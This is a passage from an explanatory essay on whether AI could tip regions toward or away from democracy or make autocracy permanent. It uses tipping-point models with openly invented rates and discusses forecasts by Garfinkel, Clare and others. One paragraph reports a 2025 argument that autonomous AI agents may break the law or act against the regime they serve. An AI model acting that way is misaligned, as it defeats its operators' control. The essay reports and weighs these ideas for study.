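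Gleditsch and Ward's data suggest that a country's chance of a transition to democracy rises steeply only once about half its neighbours are democracies. The chance of a democratic breakdown rises along a similar curve as the share of democratic neighbours falls, but its peak is only about half as high. Curves like these can give a region two stable levels of democracy.

As a simple example, suppose that where most countries are democracies, an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy in each period (p) is 4%, and a democracy's chance of becoming an autocracy (q) is 0.5%. Where most are autocracies, suppose p is 0.5% and q is 2%. A mostly democratic region then settles at 89% democracies and a mostly autocratic one at 20%. The tipping point is 50%, so a region that falls to 60% democracies climbs back to 89%, but one that falls to 45% keeps falling toward 20%.

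Protests can behave the same way. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) extends Granovetter's model to include people who will always act and people who never will. It finds two stable levels of participation with an unstable one between them. It also finds hysteresis, meaning that removing the cause of a change does not necessarily undo it.

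It is uncertain whether regions have such tipping points. Klimm calculated long-run shares for separate regions and found some largely democratic and others largely autocratic. Two stable levels would produce this pattern, but so would lasting differences in wealth. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) models sudden shifts that spread between linked systems, with the Arab Spring as one example. A shift in its model can skip one system and tip the next. But the paper says that estimating tipping points in real systems, if they exist, is an open problem.

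### Would a temporary AI advantage do lasting damage?

Rulers may benefit most from AI only until opposition movements learn to use it and courts restrict it. Whether that period does lasting damage depends on which model is right. In the model with fixed rates, the share of democracies returns to its old level once the rulers' advantage ends. In the model where neighbours have a proportional effect, the setback delays the spread of democracy but doesn't stop it, as long as *a* is larger than *b* again afterwards.

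If there is a tipping point, how long the advantage lasts matters most. Suppose AI temporarily changes p to 0.5% and q to 3% in the region with 89% democracies. If this lasts 15 years, the share falls to 58% and then recovers. If it lasts 25 years, the share falls to 45% and later settles at 20%, even though AI no longer favours rulers. With these invented numbers, the region reaches the tipping point after about 21 years.

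For the same reason, a temporary lead for democracies could have a lasting effect. This supports Dario Amodei's hope that democracies can use an early advantage in AI to bring about permanent change. But the lead would have to carry a region past its tipping point. Many of the new democracies of the early 1990s were surrounded by autocracies, and several of them soon failed.

### What these models leave out

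The models weight every country equally, so a breakdown in the United States has the same effect as one in Malawi. But a great power can change the odds of democracy in dozens of countries at once, by withdrawing its support for democrats or just by looking like a failure. The models also don't measure how many people live in democracies.

They also assume that a country's chances of changing regime do not depend on how long its current regime has lasted. Countries whose democracy recently broke down recover far more often than old autocracies democratize. If AI helps new autocrats secure their power sooner, it will remove some of the most likely transitions to democracy, and a model with a single average rate will miss that loss.

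Economic growth could help democracy. Epstein and colleagues found that richer countries were more likely to leave autocracy and to stay fully democratic. If AI makes poor countries richer, p might rise and q might fall. This is less likely if the new income goes to a government that no longer needs its workers, since the historical link between wealth and democracy comes from economies that depended on people's labour.

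The largest omission is that AI keeps changing. Closing half the gap in the third row of the table takes about 30 years, and the AI systems of that time will have little in common with those of 2026. The rates would probably change several times before the world got near 33%. The long-run share is therefore best read as the direction in which current conditions push the world.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

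Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that democracy will probably decline over the coming centuries. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two hundred years ago. Trends that last two centuries often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few hundred years, and Europe's witch-hunts began, spread and ended within about two hundred. This history alone gives little reason to expect democracy to last.

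Garfinkel adds that automation could speed up the decline by making elites less dependent on workers and soldiers, but that it might also help democracy. Elites in a very rich society might mind redistribution less, and machines that reliably counted votes and enforced the law could protect elections from interference.

His forecast applies only if, in a thousand years, there are still at least a million people and they largely govern themselves. He first gave an 80% chance that, in that case, the share living under proper democracy would be substantially smaller than it is today. He later lowered this to 65% and described the figure as mostly made up.

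Whether democracy looks unusual depends on which societies are compared. It looks normal among industrial countries, but autocracy may be the exception if the comparison includes the hunter-gatherers who lived before there were states. Anthropologists have often described these groups as egalitarian and hostile to would-be rulers, though more recent research suggests that many were larger and more unequal than that. Nobody has compiled a systematic record of how many two-century trends reversed, so saying that they "often" did could mean most of them or one in twenty.

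The choice of historical period also explains most of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Klimm. Klimm extrapolates from the last two centuries and projects that full democracy will be the most common kind of regime. Garfinkel gives weight to the five thousand years before that, when democracy was rare, and expects a future closer to that pattern. Neither period is obviously the better guide to a world with advanced AI.

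The best reply to Garfinkel is that established democracies reinforce themselves. Once a country has been a democracy for a few generations, parties, businesses and the army have all adapted to elections, and people come to see voting as part of who they are. Keeping a democracy can therefore take much less than creating one. Garfinkel accepts this but doubts that the effect would last for centuries after the original causes of democracy had gone.

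Each point is plausible over a different length of time. Habits and institutions can probably protect Denmark's democracy for decades after its government stops needing most of its workers. They offer much less protection to a country that became a democracy in 2015. No one has evidence about how well they would protect a democracy over five hundred years.

### Could AI make autocracy permanent?

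Some writers fear that AI could make democratic recovery impossible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that totalitarian regimes have often been vulnerable when a dictator died, and that AI systems would not die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. It also suggests that a world government with such support could last an extremely long time, because no rival state could challenge it.

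The political scientist Ian Bremmer makes a milder claim in an essay in Nepali Times. He has long argued that very open and very closed countries are both stable, while those in between are likely to break down under stress. Klimm's data fit this well. Bremmer expects AI to make both very open and very closed countries more fragile at first, and later to make the closed ones more stable than the open ones. He supports the second prediction with examples of governments that have tightened control, but doesn't estimate how much AI contributed.

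The most extreme possibility is that a totalitarian regime, which demands complete obedience from the whole population, comes to control humanity's future. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Stephen Clare, 2024), published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says such a regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. In the past, foreign enemies, domestic resistance or a failed succession has ended such regimes, and Clare explains how advanced AI might overcome all three. He still puts the chance below 1%, partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose estimate 80,000 Hours also reports, gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

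These low figures apply only to stable totalitarianism, and they do not mean that AI is unlikely to prolong ordinary autocracies. Sixty dictatorships that each lasted 150 years would not count as stable totalitarianism, even though several generations in each country would live and die under the same regime.

Other writers think autocracies that use AI will still be able to collapse, or will collapse more easily. Farrell and colleagues expect AI trained on false reports to mislead the rulers who rely on it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* describes a mathematical model of how such errors build up even without AI. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they let him make worse decisions. If the model is right, AI that made repression easier could also make a fatal mistake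 more likely. AI advisers could reduce that risk, since they might be both loyal and competent, but only if the dictator allowed them to contradict him.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autocracies face two further dangers. Autonomous AI agents may break the law or act against the regime, and a government cannot punish them as it punishes people. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The first danger is real, although a democracy that relied on such agents would face it too. The second is less serious, because unemployed citizens threaten a ruler only if they can organise and his forces might refuse to stop them, and AI may make both less likely.

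### What permanence would require

Making an autocracy permanent is much harder than making it last longer. With a 1.5% yearly chance of democratizing, an autocracy has even odds of surviving for 46 years. Halving that chance doubles the period to 92 years. For even odds of surviving a thousand years, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 0.07%, less than a twentieth of the starting figure.

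A ruler could not make an autocracy permanent by removing just one danger. Judging by Milan Svolik's count of how authoritarian leaders fell, AI that stopped every uprising but no coups would have saved only about a tenth of those who lost power by unconstitutional means. A regime can outlast its leader, but it also faces more than one danger. A permanent autocracy would have to survive coups, uprisings, wars, economic crises and its own mistakes for centuries.

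Succession may be the hardest problem. A dictator could order an AI system to carry out his wishes after his death, and 80,000 Hours suggests that error-correction techniques could keep its goals from changing. But his heirs would sometimes want to change its instructions, for example to end a ruinous war. If they could, they would be the real rulers, and one of them might liberalise, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. If nobody could, the system would have to deal with events the dictator never imagined, using goals it could not revise. A capable enough AI might manage this, but the dictator would have to trust it completely, because he would not live to see the result.

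The regime would also need to make or buy chips, electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and keep rival states from overtaking it. Rivalry is a strong protection against permanent autocracy as long as there are many independent countries. If the world had 92 autocracies, each with an independent 0.07% chance of democratizing each year, at least one would almost certainly become a democracy within a century. It might not inspire the others, but it would give people elsewhere a working example. Worldwide permanent autocracy therefore requires either a single dominant power or something that protects every autocracy at once, such as a shared AI system, though sharing a system would also expose them all to its weaknesses.

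A permanent autocracy is possible in principle, but it would require AI far more capable and reliable than anything in 2026, and a ruler who gets it before his rivals do. Autocracies that last two or three times as long as they used to would require much less.

### Which countries are most exposed?

A pilot index from 2026 tries to measure how exposed 27 countries are to AI's harmful effects. It covers economic inequality, the quality of public information, divisions among elites, the state's ability to regulate AI, and polarization. The index puts each indicator on a common scale and averages the results, with higher scores meaning lower exposure. Denmark scored highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6, and the ten highest-ranked countries were all liberal democracies.

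The ranking is not very informative, because 88 of the 117 indicators measure the general health of democracy, not AI. A country with good courts and a free press will therefore score well however its government uses AI. The creators included these indicators because they reasoned that the same AI is more dangerous where power is already concentrated. That assumption is reasonable, but the index can't be used as evidence for it because the scores already depend on it.

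Rankings also depend on how the scores are averaged. A simple average lets a strong result in one area make up for a weak one in another, while a geometric average, which multiplies the scores, gives a lower score when results are uneven. New Zealand ranks 10th with a simple average but 19th with a geometric one, because it does relatively badly on polarization. The creators acknowledge this, as well as the low internal consistency of their polarization measure.

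The index also leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, which its creators hope to add later. This is a serious gap, because replacing officials who might refuse orders is one of the main ways AI could help an elected leader take full control. The index doesn't count ways AI could help democracy either. "Exposure" also means something different at each end of the ranking. China has no democracy to lose, so its low score can only mean that autocracy there may become more entrenched, while a backsliding democracy with close elections could change its regime within a few years.

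*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) looks at particular AI systems instead of whole countries. It finds that the features that help authoritarian control, such as merged databases, weak oversight and excessive reliance on automated decisions, are not closely tied to the type of regime and do not depend on advanced or accurate AI. A highly ranked democracy could therefore already be running systems that a later government could misuse.

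A more useful index would score the health of a country's democracy separately from its use of AI. The AI score could reflect whether the police can search merged databases without a warrant, who controls the most popular chatbots, how many of its officials' decisions the government has automated, and whether outsiders can audit the systems. Researchers could then compare countries with similar democracy scores and test whether democracy declined faster over the following five or ten years in those with worse AI scores. The pilot index is too new for anyone to have done this, and its 27 countries would probably be too few.
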